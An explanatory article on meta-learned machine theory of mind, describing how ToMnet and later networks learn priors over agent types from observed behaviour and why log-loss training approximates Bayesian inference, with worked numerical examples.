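# Meta-learned machine theory of mind: neural networks that learn priors over kinds of agents

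## Predicting an unfamiliar agent from a few observations

Machine theory of mind is the area of artificial intelligence research on programs that predict what other agents will do. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal, a robot, or a video game character. In the meta-learned version, a neural network learns from brief observations of many agents until it can predict what a new one will do from only a handful of observations.

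Suppose a stranger comes into a square at lunchtime, walks past a food stall near the gate and buys lunch at another stall on the far side. Most onlookers would bet that the stranger will go to the far stall again tomorrow, because the stranger likes the food there. They saw only the walk and the purchase, and inferred the liking. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who studied chimpanzees, described this ability as a theory of mind. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They thought the word "theory" apt because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because the inferences yield predictions about behaviour.

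Such predictions depend mostly on the agent's goals and beliefs. A goal is an outcome that the agent acts to bring about, such as eating noodles. A belief is whatever the agent takes to be true, rightly or wrongly. If the stranger crosses the square, finds the far stall shut and walks back to the near one, the onlooker learns that the stranger wanted the far stall more than the near one and believed it was open. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar psychology experiment. People watched from above as an agent walked around a campus looking for food trucks that it could not always see. They judged from a single path how much the agent wanted each truck and where it believed the trucks were.

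The onlooker, however, has to predict behaviour, which can be described more neutrally as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For example, a policy might assign a probability of 0.9 to walking on when the agent is at the gate and the near stall is on the left. Goals and beliefs are one way to explain why an agent has its policy. A predictor could in principle get the policy right without representing goals or beliefs, and much of the dispute about trained networks is over whether they do this.

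An agent type is a group of agents that share a way of behaving. For example, people who walk to a favourite stall are one type, and people who buy from whichever stall is nearest are another. Two people who both have a favourite stall may have different favourites, so an onlooker who knows only their type still has to learn which stall each prefers. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) call types "species" in *Machine Theory of Mind*, which introduced ToMnet, the founding network for meta-learned machine theory of mind.

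### Why the observations are not enough

The stranger's walk could be explained by a favourite stall, a long queue at the near stall, an errand on the far side of the square, or a whim. The walk alone doesn't favour any of these explanations, so the onlooker's confidence must come from somewhere else. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) make the general point that no learning algorithm is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a learner can only do well by assuming something about the problem in advance.

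Probability theory has a standard way to combine such assumptions with what the onlooker has seen. Write *D* for the observations so far, *k* for an agent type and *a* for a possible next action. Then

P(a | D) = Σₖ P(k | D) × P(a | k, D)

The posterior predictive is the probability of the agent's next action, averaged over every type of agent it could still be. Each type contributes the probability that an agent of that type, having behaved as observed, would take the action, weighted by the probability that the agent belongs to that type, given the observations.

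The first factor, P(k | D), is the posterior: the probability of the type after the observations. It depends on the prior, P(k), which is the probability of the type before the onlooker has seen this agent do anything. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(k | D) = P(D | k) × P(k) / P(D)

Here P(D | k) is the probability that an agent of type *k* would behave as observed, and dividing by P(D) makes the posteriors of all types sum to one.

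An example with invented numbers shows how much the prediction depends on the prior. Suppose that 80 per cent of the customers in the square always buy from a favourite stall, which is equally likely to be either one. The other 20 per cent buy from the nearer stall on all but one visit in fifty. The stranger has just walked to the far stall. The probability of doing that is 0.5 for a customer with a favourite and 0.02 for one who usually chooses the nearer stall. Multiplying each by its prior gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004. The posterior probability that the stranger has a favourite is therefore 0.4 / 0.404, or about 99 per cent, and so is the chance that the stranger crosses the square again tomorrow.

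If only the prior changes, so that one customer in a hundred has a favourite stall, the same walk gives that type a posterior probability of about 20 per cent, and the chance of a second crossing falls to about 22 per cent. The most likely explanation is then that the customer normally takes the nearest stall and happened to wander.

The factor P(a | k, D) also depends on an inference about the individual. If a customer has a favourite stall, the onlooker does not know beforehand which one it is, but on these assumptions a single purchase settles it. The walk is therefore evidence about both the customer's type and the individual within that type. Drawing both conclusions together is called hierarchical inference, and it explains why some observations are more informative than others, such as why a detour is better evidence of a preference than a short walk. If the stranger in the first square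 had bought at the near stall, the favourite-stall type would have a posterior of only 67 per cent, since both types often do this. If the stranger then came in by the opposite gate the next day, so that yesterday's stall was now the distant one, the chance of a return to it would be about 68 per cent.

Rabinowitz and colleagues gave their network a version of this problem. In a simulated grid with four objects, a fifth of the agents received a large penalty for every step, so they mostly took the closest object. When the network had watched an agent make a long trip to an object, it predicted that the agent would seek the same object again from any starting point. If the agent had taken the closest object instead, the network predicted that it would generally go to whichever object was closest the next time.

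### Priors and inductive biases

The evidence often supports only the claim that a network which predicts in this way has an inductive bias, though it may also have a prior. An inductive bias is any tendency of a learner to favour some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell's 1980 definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", other than strict consistency with the examples. A prior is an unusually explicit kind of inductive bias, because it attaches a probability to each hypothesis before the data come in.

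A learner can have an inductive bias without an explicit prior. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) traces inductive bias to a network's architecture, training algorithm and training data. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same small filters all over a picture, so it tends to treat a shape alike wherever it appears. Nobody has to assign a probability to the hypothesis that position does not matter. According to the glossary in Griffiths (2010), Bayesian inference makes explicit the set of hypotheses that a learner considers, while other learning algorithms may leave it implicit.

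The two notions are distinct even for a learner that uses Bayes' rule. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) counts Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, as an inductive bias of Bayesian inference itself.

An experiment on language shows how a network can acquire the bias without the list of hypotheses. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, began with an explicit prior that favoured formal languages with short descriptions. A formal language is a set of strings that follow an abstract rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". They drew many languages from the prior and trained a network on them to find starting weights from which it could learn a new language quickly. They then tested it on 56 languages held out of this training. An ordinary network needed about ten times as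 many examples as a Bayesian program to reach the same accuracy, while the specially trained network came close to the Bayesian program.

Both networks had the same architecture and learned each test language by the same procedure, so the advantage must come from the starting weights. This is good evidence of a strong inductive bias but weaker evidence of a stored prior, because a network can learn languages with short descriptions quickly without storing a probability for each language in its weights. Similarly, a network could predict an unfamiliar agent from a few observations without storing a probability for each kind of agent.

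### Learning slowly across agents, adapting quickly to one

McCoy and Griffiths used a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, in which a system uses its experience of many tasks to learn new ones better. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes the usual setup as two loops. In the inner loop, a learner works on a single task. In the outer loop, the training procedure adjusts the learner's inductive biases so that it does better in the inner loop. The paper compares this adjustment to learning a prior.

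Binz and colleagues explain the loops using the example of a biologist who has found three members of a new insect species, 16, 12 and 15 centimetres long, and wants to predict the length of the next. The average of the three is 14.3 centimetres. If the mean lengths of insect species centre on 10 centimetres with a standard deviation of 3, and individuals vary around their own species' mean with a standard deviation of 2, Bayes' rule gives an expected length of about 13.8 centimetres, slightly closer to the average across species.

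A network can come to make the same adjustment without anyone writing those figures into it. In the outer loop, it reads lengths from one simulated species after another and predicts the next length each time, and the training procedure changes its weights to make the true lengths more probable under its predictions. This is slow. Once it is over, the weights stay fixed. The inner loop then consists only of reading the three measurements and producing a prediction, and what changes from one species to the next is the network's internal activity. (McCoy and Griffiths's network differs here: it does adjust its weights for every new language, from a good starting point.)

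A network that predicts agents' behaviour learns slowly during meta-training, when it observes many agents and its weights come to reflect what they have in common. It can then adapt quickly to each new agent by computing a summary of that agent's past actions and using it to make predictions.

The learner still needs assumptions. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) describes the problem in Bayesian terms. The environment has a true distribution over tasks, which the learner does not know. The learner starts with a "hyper-prior", a probability distribution over candidate priors, and revises it as it sees more tasks. If none of the candidates suits the environment, more training will not produce a good one. But the assumptions can be much weaker. For example, a designer might assume only that customers fall into a few types, and let the network learn what the types are and how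 common each one is.

Training produces amortised inference, in which a network gives the answer directly instead of doing a fresh calculation for each case. Applying Bayes' rule from scratch means going through every type, and every possible individual within each type, whenever a new agent appears. With amortisation, most of that work happens once, during training, and later predictions need little computation. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose amortisation because an observer has to keep up with an agent as it acts. The drawback is that a wrong mix of customers is harder to correct. A researcher can fix it in a Bayesian model by changing one number, but a network has no such number and will probably need more training.

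### The Sally-Anne test and three views of the trained network

Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test as a standard way to check whether a child predicts another person's actions from that person's beliefs or from the facts. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and while she is away Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the basket" knows the marble is in the box but has attributed to Sally the false belief that it is still in the basket.

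Rabinowitz and colleagues built a grid version of this test, and they take their results as evidence that a network can learn about agents from behaviour alone. They say that meta-training produces something that corresponds to a prior over agents, and that observing a particular agent produces something that corresponds to a posterior. They also say that an implicit understanding that agents can hold false beliefs can emerge without being programmed in. They present many of the early problems of theory of mind as simple learning problems when formulated the right way.

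Researchers in the Bayesian tradition instead build in the assumption that agents plan more or less rationally, and reason back from actions to the goals and beliefs that would make those actions sensible. This method is known as inverse planning. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, calls Bayesian theory of mind the mainstream way of handling uncertainty in the field. One attraction of the approach is that it needs less data. Mao and colleagues report an objection by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old, which for an infant would mean 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. This is a serious problem for ToMnet as an account of infants, but much less of one if it is judged as engineering. Lake (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist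 models*, writes that Bayesian models make it easy to test different kinds of prior knowledge, while neural networks make it easier to avoid over-simplifying behaviour.

A trained network may have learned only a shortcut, meaning a rule that gives right answers in training for reasons that have little to do with minds, rather than a prior over agents or a model of rational ones. Cuzzolin cites work that recommends tests in complex, open-ended environments for this reason. Shortcuts can be hard to spot. In the square, the rule "the stranger will walk to the same place as yesterday" is right on most days. It is right even on the day after the far stall has moved round the corner without the stranger's knowledge, so a network that followed it would pass a simple false-belief test with no notion of belief. The rule would fail only if the stranger had watched the stall move.

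## How ToMnet is built and trained

ToMnet's training task partly determines whether it learned a prior over agents or a collection of shortcuts. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on one kind of exercise, repeated millions of times. The network receives a few episodes of one agent's past behaviour, usually along with the beginning of a new episode, and must predict what the agent will do next. An episode is one run through a maze, which ends when the agent takes an object or runs out of time.

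### One training example

Each maze is a gridworld, a board of 11 by 11 squares with a few randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. When it walks onto an object, it consumes the object and the episode ends.

For each training example, the procedure draws an agent from the population, say one that prefers the blue object. The network receives no name or type label for this agent, only a record of its past episodes, each in a different maze. The experiments with the most complex agents used four past episodes, while in simpler experiments the number varied and was sometimes zero. The procedure then runs the same agent in a new maze and cuts the episode at a random moment. The steps before the cut form the partial current episode, and the state of the maze at the cut, including the agent's position, is the query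 state.

The network uses these three inputs to predict the agent's next action and some facts about the rest of the episode. Training compares the predictions with what the agent did and adjusts the weights to make the true outcome more probable.

The network receives the whole maze and every move, but not the agent's rewards, policy or field of view. The task differs from imitation learning, in which a network learns to act as a demonstrator does, because ToMnet never has to navigate a maze itself. The agent it observes may also have less information than ToMnet and act badly as a result.

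Rabinowitz and colleagues describe each maze as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions with incomplete information. Such a model normally includes the rewards and the rule for what the decision-maker can see. They assign both to the agent instead. A maze is then only a set of states, a set of actions and the rules by which actions change states, while agent *i* is a bundle of five things:

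Aᵢ = (Ωᵢ, ωᵢ, Rᵢ, γᵢ, πᵢ)

Ωᵢ is the set of observations the agent can have, ωᵢ determines which one it gets in each state, Rᵢ is its reward function, γᵢ is the rate at which it discounts later rewards, and πᵢ is its policy, which need not be a good one. Two agents in the same maze can therefore want different objects and see different amounts of the maze.

### The character, mental state and prediction nets

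ToMnet consists of three networks that train together. The character net reads each past episode separately and turns it into a vector, a short list of numbers. The character embedding is the sum of these vectors:

e_char = Σⱼ f_θ(τⱼ)

Here τⱼ is the trajectory (the sequence of states and actions) of past episode *j*, and f_θ is the character net with weights θ. The embedding has eight numbers for the most complex agents.

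The net represents each step of a trajectory as a stack of 11 by 11 layers, with one layer for the walls, one for the agent, one for each object, and five for the action. A convolutional network processes each step, and a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of the sequence, combines the steps into one vector.

Summing has some convenient consequences. The order of the episodes makes no difference, which suits agents that carry nothing over from one episode to the next. The number of episodes can vary, and with none at all the embedding is simply zero. Summing also resembles the way evidence accumulates under Bayes' rule. If an agent's episodes are independent of one another, then

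log P(τ₁, …, τₙ | agent) = Σⱼ log P(τⱼ | agent)

so a network that stored something like log-probabilities for each episode could pool them by adding. The architecture permits this solution without forcing the network to find it. (For the simplest agents, which act at random, Rabinowitz and colleagues used a recurrent network to combine the episodes instead.)

The mental state net reads the current episode up to the step before the query, along with the character embedding:

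e_mental = g_φ(τ_current up to step t − 1, e_char)

The mental state network needs the character embedding because the same steps can mean different things in different agents. An agent that walks past the blue object may dislike blue or may be unable to see it. The mental state embedding keeps the maze's layout, with 32 numbers for each square and 3,872 in all, so it can store information about places, such as where the agent has already been.

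Finally, the prediction net combines both embeddings with the query state x_t to estimate the agent's policy:

π̂(a | x_t, e_char, e_mental)

The "character" embedding gets its information from an agent's past episodes, and the "mental state" embedding gets its information from the current episode. The names describe these sources and don't establish what the embeddings contain. The training described so far optimizes both embeddings only to improve the predictions, and never compares them with the agent's true preferences or beliefs.

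### What the network predicts

In most of the experiments the network makes three predictions. It gives a probability for each of the five possible next actions, and for each object it gives the probability that the agent will consume it by the end of the episode. It also predicts the successor representation, a map of where the agent will spend the rest of the episode, in which earlier visits count for more. For a square *s* the true value is

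SR_γ(s) = (1/Z) Σ_Δt γ^Δt × I(agent is on s at step t + Δt)

The sum runs over the remaining steps of the episode. I is 1 if the agent is on the square at that step and 0 otherwise, and Z makes the values for all squares sum to one. The discount γ sets how much weight later visits get. Rabinowitz and colleagues used 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. A visit ten steps from now has about a thousandth of the weight of the present position when γ is 0.5, and about nine tenths when it is 0.99.

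Each prediction has its own loss, a number that training tries to make small:

L_action = −log π̂(a_t | x_t, e_char, e_mental)

L_consumption = −Σₒ log p(cₒ | x_t, e_char, e_mental)

L_SR = −Σ_γ Σ_s SR_γ(s) × log ŜR_γ(s)

In the first line, a_t is the action the agent took. If the network gave that action a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22, while a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The second line applies the same rule to each object *o*, where cₒ indicates whether the agent consumed it. The third line compares the predicted map ŜR with the true one. The three losses have equal weight.

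Rabinowitz and colleagues updated the weights two million times, each time averaging the loss over 16 agents. This gives 32 million examples, which matches the figure in Jara-Ettinger's objection. Training on the random agents took only 40,000 updates. The researchers say they picked sensible-looking settings and did not tune them systematically, so a better network of the same kind is probably possible.

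### The agents in the training populations

The simplest agents ignore the maze and choose among the five actions with fixed probabilities, so one might go left nine times in ten wherever it is. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew 1,000 such agents for each training population and used them to compare ToMnet's predictions with exact Bayesian answers.

The next population consists of planners that see the entire maze and act optimally given their own rewards. They use value iteration, which computes the best total reward obtainable from every square by repeatedly updating each square's value from those of its neighbours. Each planner has its own rewards for the four objects, drawn so that one is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. The penalty is 0.01 for a move and 0.05 for bumping into a wall.

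The most complex agents are themselves neural networks, which Rabinowitz and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. Their mazes contain a fifth object, the subgoal. An agent earns the most by visiting the subgoal first and then consuming its preferred object. There are three types:

- Blind agents receive only their own previous action and reward, though they have a memory. They tend to go straight on until they hit a wall, and then turn.
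- Sighted agents without memory see a window of 5 by 5 squares around themselves and react only to what is in it. They consume objects opportunistically.
- Sighted agents with memory see the same window and can remember what was in it earlier. They explore the interior and look for the subgoal.

The training set for this experiment contained 120 neural agents, derived from 30 independently trained networks. There were ten networks of each of three types, trained from different random starting points. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained each network to prefer one particular object, then made three more agents from it by permuting the object channels in its input, so that the set covered four preferred objects. For example, if the blue and pink channels are swapped, a network that learned to seek blue will seek pink. The test set also had 120 agents, derived from another 30 networks.

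The copies of a sighted network seek different things but share all its habits of movement. A blind network can't see the objects, so its copies don't differ at all, and the 40 blind agents among the 120 used for training amount to ten. For each kind of network, Rabinowitz and colleagues ran 33 training runs, kept the 20 networks that earned the most reward, and divided those at random between training and test. ToMnet therefore learns about neural agents from a few dozen fairly competent networks. The test is still a fair measure of whether it can predict networks it has never seen, as long as they come from the same process.

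### Inferring goals

With the planners, Rabinowitz and colleagues first tested ToMnet by giving it one complete past episode and the opening position of a new maze. Its predictions of the agent's next action, the object it would choose and its route qualitatively matched what the agents did.

They then gave the network much less evidence. It received only single snapshots, each showing one position and one action, from between zero and ten past mazes. A snapshot of an agent stepping left shows only that something to the left may be attractive. Even so, the more snapshots the network had, the more probability it gave to the agent's true next action.

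With no snapshots, the network's predictions were still better than chance. It predicted that agents would move out of corners, and that they would take an object if it was the only one within reach. The network had no information about the individual agent, so these predictions must reflect what the agents in the population have in common. They are the most direct sign in these experiments of something that works like a prior.

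Once it had snapshots, the network combined the two sources of information. In one maze, it had evidence that the agent preferred the pink object, and it predicted moves towards pink from most squares. But in a closed chamber in the corner, where the agent could reach only the blue object, it predicted that the agent would take blue. That prediction is correct for these planners, because every further move is penalised and consuming any object ends the episode.

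Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, the usual technique for recovering goals from behaviour, the network did this without having to estimate a reward function. Its character embedding still contained information about the agents' preferences. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the embedding to two numbers and plotted 100 agents, the agents separated by preferred object, and those the network had not yet observed fell in the middle. The same thing happened when the network had to predict only the next action. This shows that preferences are easy to read from the embedding in this task, where little else distinguishes the agents.

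In the last goal experiment, a fifth of the planners had a large penalty of 0.5 per move. Suppose an agent's favourite object is six steps away and a nearly worthless one is two steps away. An ordinary planner gets 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 from the favourite and about −0.02 from the other, so it goes to the favourite. A planner with the large penalty gets 1 − 3 = −2 from the favourite and −1 from the other, so it goes to the nearer object. It would choose the favourite only if getting there took fewer than two extra steps.

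A single long detour therefore all but rules out the high move cost. A short trip settles less. With four objects in reach, an ordinary planner's favourite should be the closest about a quarter of the time, while agents with the high cost take the closest object almost always. Bayes' rule then gives each kind a probability of about one half:

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5

ToMnet's predictions had the same asymmetry, but Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate it with one example of each kind of trip and don't report how often the network predicted it correctly across the population, so this is weaker evidence than the improvement with more snapshots.

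### Removing and shuffling the embeddings

Rabinowitz and colleagues ran ablations, removing parts of ToMnet to find out what they contribute. They trained versions without the character net, without the mental state net, and without either, all on the neural agents. In trained networks, they also shuffled the embeddings among the agents in a batch, so that the prediction net usually received another agent's embedding. The losses on the 120 test agents were as follows (lower is better).

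| Version of ToMnet | Next action | Object consumed | Successor representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither net | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Character net only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Mental state net only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Both nets | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both, character embeddings shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |
| Both, mental state embeddings shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 | 2.33 |
| Both, all embeddings shuffled | 2.02 | 0.77 | 3.31 |

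A network that gave all five actions equal probability would have a next-action loss of 1.61, assuming natural logarithms. The version with neither net, which received only the query state, reached 1.12. So more than half of the improvement from 1.61 to 0.73 came from what the network learned about agents in general during training, and the rest from observing the individual.

The character net's input, the past episodes, accounts for nearly all of the improvement in predicting which object the agent will consume, as one would expect if the character embedding carries preferences. The mental state net's input, the current episode, adds little to that prediction but helps predict the next action. The version with only the mental state net generalized worst to new agents. Its action loss rose from 0.83 on the training agents to 0.98 on the test agents, while the version with only the character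 net went from 0.84 to 0.86.

Shuffling the character embeddings raised the action loss to 1.69, well above the 1.12 of a network trained without them. A network with no information about the individual spreads its predictions across several actions, while one given the wrong agent's embedding makes confident mistakes. The higher loss is good evidence that the prediction net relies on the embeddings, but it is a poor measure of how much information they hold, because shuffling also produces combinations that never occurred in training, such as a blind agent's past with a sighted agent's present. The versions trained without a net provide a better measure.

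### Later designs

In ToMnet the character embedding is one more input to a prediction net whose weights are the same for every agent. In *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) introduced Trait-ToM, in which a second network uses the embedding to generate some of those weights. These "fast weights" differ for each agent, so past behaviour changes how the prediction net processes the present situation. They tested Trait-ToM on 32 kinds of agent that search for a key and a door. For agents that guess where an object is and go there to check, it identified the current intention 82 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for ToMnet. The order of training affected accuracy far more than the design did. When the models were trained on one kind of agent at a time, without returning to earlier kinds, accuracy on the guess-and-check agents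 fell to between 47 and 56 per cent for both designs.

*Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the plain sum over past episodes with a memory from which the observer retrieves relevant past behaviour.

ToMnet is an outside observer with a full view of the environment. In *ToMCAT*, Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio (2025) made the observer one of two teammates in a simulated kitchen, with only a partial view. The observer's embeddings feed a diffusion model, which generates a plan by gradually refining random noise. Sequeira and colleagues average the episode vectors instead of summing them, so the average alone can't distinguish one episode from four identical ones. When the agent had four past episodes of its teammate, the pair delivered a little over one soup per episode, about twice as many as with a planner that lacked this information. With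 no past episodes, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Sequeira and colleagues had always supplied four episodes in training, and they now recommend varying the number and sometimes giving none, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did with the planners.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) returns to an explicit list of types to help an agent work with an unfamiliar partner. The method groups training partners by how well they play with one another, then trains a specialist policy and an intention-predicting network for each group. With a new partner, the program picks the specialist whose group's network agrees best with a general network trained on all the groups. It matched or beat a single all-purpose policy in six of seven kitchens when the agents could see everything, and in all seven when they could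 not. The method derives the groups from data but relies on a preset list of 44 possible intentions. If that list is too coarse, partners with different strategies can look alike.

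## The case that meta-training produces Bayesian inference over agent types

ToMnet is argued to approximate Bayesian inference over agent types, even though it has no list of types and its training data contain no type labels. The argument is based on how the training procedure samples agents and how the loss function scores predictions about them.

### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

For each training example, the procedure draws an agent from the population, and the network has to predict the agent's next action *a* from its past behaviour *D*.

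In the first square from the introduction, 80 per cent of customers have a favourite stall, and the others buy from the nearer stall on all but one visit in fifty. If 10,000 customers come in by the same gate two days running, 4,000 customers with a favourite walk to the far stall on the first day, along with 40 of the others. On the second day, all 4,000 go back, but only about one of the 40 does. So about 99 per cent of the customers who walked to the far stall on the first day do so again on the second.

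The answer that Bayes' rule gave is also a frequency in the data, so a network could match it by learning how often customers with a given past do each thing next, without representing types. These frequencies already reflect the Bayesian update because customers who rarely walk to the far stall are rare among those who have just done so. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that this way of sampling applies Bayes' rule implicitly.

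The loss gives the network a reason to learn these frequencies. Let p(a | D) be the posterior predictive, which is also how often agents with past *D* take each action next, and let q(a | D) be the network's prediction. Because −log q equals −log p + log(p/q), the expected loss for a given past splits into two parts:

−Σₐ p(a | D) log q(a | D) = −Σₐ p(a | D) log p(a | D) + Σₐ p(a | D) log [p(a | D) / q(a | D)]

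The first part on the right is the entropy of the next action, the uncertainty that would remain even for an observer who knew the population perfectly. It doesn't depend on the network. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the prediction is from the posterior predictive. It can't be negative. The logarithm of any number *x* is at most *x* − 1, so

Σₐ p log(q/p) ≤ Σₐ p × (q/p − 1) = Σₐ q − Σₐ p = 0

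and the two sides are equal only when q and p agree on every action. Averaging over all the pasts that the population produces gives the total:

expected loss = average entropy + average divergence

Training can reduce only the divergence, which reaches zero when the network outputs the posterior predictive for every past, so the best possible observer is Bayesian.

In the square, where the true frequency is 0.99, a prediction of 0.99 has an expected loss of 0.056. An underconfident prediction of 0.80 raises the loss to 0.237, and an overconfident one of 0.999 raises it to 0.070. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the network towards the right degree of confidence as well as the right choice of stall.

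The same reasoning applies to ToMnet's other two predictions, since their losses have the same form. For each object, the best output is the posterior predictive probability that the agent will consume it. For the successor representation, the best output is the average of the maps the agent might produce, weighted by their probability.

### When the result applies

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) names two conditions a trained network must meet. Realisability means that some setting of the weights makes the network compute the Bayesian answer, which requires enough capacity. Convergence means that training finds such a setting.

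Training must also sample enough agents, because the network can learn their distribution only from that sample. The test agents must come from the same distribution. A network that has learned the first square perfectly will be badly wrong in the second, where only one customer in a hundred has a favourite stall.

The Bayesian predictor comes with a guarantee that shows how much depends on the population. The probability it gives to a whole sequence of actions is an average over types, so it is at least P(k) times the probability that type *k* alone would give. After taking negative logarithms, this becomes

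loss of the Bayesian predictor ≤ loss of a predictor that knew the type from the start + log(1 / P(k))

Customers who usually choose the nearer stall have a prior of 0.2, so not knowing their type adds at most 1.6 to the observer's total prediction loss, however many visits it has to predict. If the prior were one in a thousand, the limit would be 6.9. A type that never occurs in the population has a prior of zero, so no limit is guaranteed.

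### What the network has to remember

Ortega and colleagues extend the argument from a single prediction to a sequence of any kind. At each step, a network with memory reads the latest observation, updates its memory and predicts what comes next:

(πₜ, mₜ) = f(xₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₁)

Here x is an observation, m is the memory state and π is the prediction. Training sums the log loss over all steps and resets the memory before each new sequence. If the conditions hold, the function f that minimises this total outputs the posterior predictive at every step. With the weights fixed, the network adapts to the current agent only through its memory.

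The memory must then contain everything in the past that helps predict the future. If two pasts call for different predictions but leave the memory in the same state, the network makes the same prediction after both, so at least one prediction is wrong and the divergence is above zero. Statisticians call a summary that avoids this problem a sufficient statistic. Genewein and colleagues also prove that a predictor with no memory can't in general approach the Bayesian answer, however flexible it is in other ways.

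Coin tosses are a simple case. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian probability of heads after *h* heads and *t* tails is (h + 1) / (h + t + 2). The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so the two counts are a sufficient statistic, and the possible pairs of counts form a grid. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells to predict sequences of ten tosses from coins with different biases. When they plotted the network's memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a very similar grid.

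The loss does not force a network to forget the order of the tosses, since a network that remembered it could predict just as accurately. Ortega and colleagues note that training runs from different starting weights can produce different internal organisations. In ToMnet, the character embedding takes the place of the memory. It is the prediction net's only information about the agent's past episodes, so it has to contain whatever in them is relevant.

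### ToMnet and the random agents

The agents that ignore the maze provide the most direct test of whether ToMnet comes close to the Bayesian answer, because for them that answer is a short formula. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew each agent's five action probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. They defined each agent type by a single parameter α, shared by all five actions, which controls how evenly the agents spread their choices. At α = 0.01, almost every agent repeats one action nearly all the time, and that action varies from agent to agent. At α = 3, most agents mix all five actions.

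They trained a separate network on 1,000 agents of each type. The network saw between zero and ten single moves by an agent, each in a different maze, and predicted its first move in a new maze. If the agent has made *n* moves so far, of which nᵢ were action *i*, the exact Bayesian prediction is

P(next action is i | D) = (nᵢ + α) / (n + 5α)

The parameter α works like a count of imaginary earlier observations of each action, so a single real observation outweighs them when α is small and hardly matters when α is large.

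Before the first observation, the formula gives every action a probability of 0.2 whatever the value of α. Suppose the agent then moves left. At α = 0.01, the probability of another move left rises to 1.01 / 1.05 = 0.96, while at α = 3 it rises only to 4 / 16 = 0.25. Two networks with very different priors can therefore make identical predictions about an agent they have never observed, and differ only in how quickly their predictions change as evidence arrives.

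Rabinowitz and colleagues plotted the trained networks' predictions against the formula, after one and after five observations of the same action, and report that the networks learned to approximate it. Networks trained with a lower α correctly predicted that agents would be more repetitive. The paper shows this comparison only in plots and gives no overall measure of the remaining error.

They also tested each network on types that it had not trained on. The formula shows how much the wrong prior should increase the loss. If an observer with the prior for α = 0.01 sees one move by an agent from the α = 3 population, its expected loss on the next move is 3.50, compared with 1.60 with the correct prior. Giving all five actions equal probability would result in a loss of only 1.61. The opposite mistake increases the loss less. After one move by an agent from the α = 0.01 population, an observer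 that wrongly assumes α = 3 has an expected loss of 1.40, compared with 0.21 with the correct prior.

ToMnet made better predictions about new agents of the type it had trained on, which is the best evidence in the experiment for a learned prior. The networks had the same architecture and training procedure, so only the population of agents each was trained on can explain why they drew different conclusions from the same move.

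#### Two types at once

Rabinowitz and colleagues then trained a network on a mixture of the α = 0.01 and α = 3 agents. The observer must now use hierarchical inference to infer both the agent's type and its preferred actions. The table below gives the exact Bayesian answers when the two types are equally common.

| Moves seen so far | Probability that the agent is of the α = 0.01 type | Probability that the next move is left |
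|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Left | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Left, left | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Left, left, left | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Left, up | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The first step left gives no evidence about the type, because a random member of either type goes left with probability 0.2. The weights stay equal, so the predicted probability of a second step left is the average of 0.96 for the α = 0.01 type and 0.25 for the other, or 0.61. After the agent steps left again, the weight on the α = 0.01 type rises to 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.25) = 0.79. The probability of another step left also rises within each type, to 0.98 and 0.29. The new prediction is 0.79 × 0.98 + 0.21 × 0.29, or about 0.84.

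If the second move is up instead, the weight shifts towards the α = 3 type. After going left once, an agent of the α = 0.01 type goes up next with probability 0.01 / 1.05, or about 0.0095. For the α = 3 type the probability is 3 / 16, or about 0.19. The weight on the α = 0.01 type therefore falls to 5 per cent. For the next move, the observer predicts left and up with probability 0.25 each and the other three actions with probability 0.17 each, which is almost what it would predict for an agent known to be of the α = 3 type.

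An observer with a single compromise prior couldn't reproduce this. With α at about 0.19, it would also give left a probability of 0.61 after one move left. But after two moves left it would give 0.74, where the correct answer is 0.84, and after left and then up it would give 0.40, where the correct answer is 0.25. The mixture therefore tests for hierarchical inference, but only when the observer has seen more than one move.

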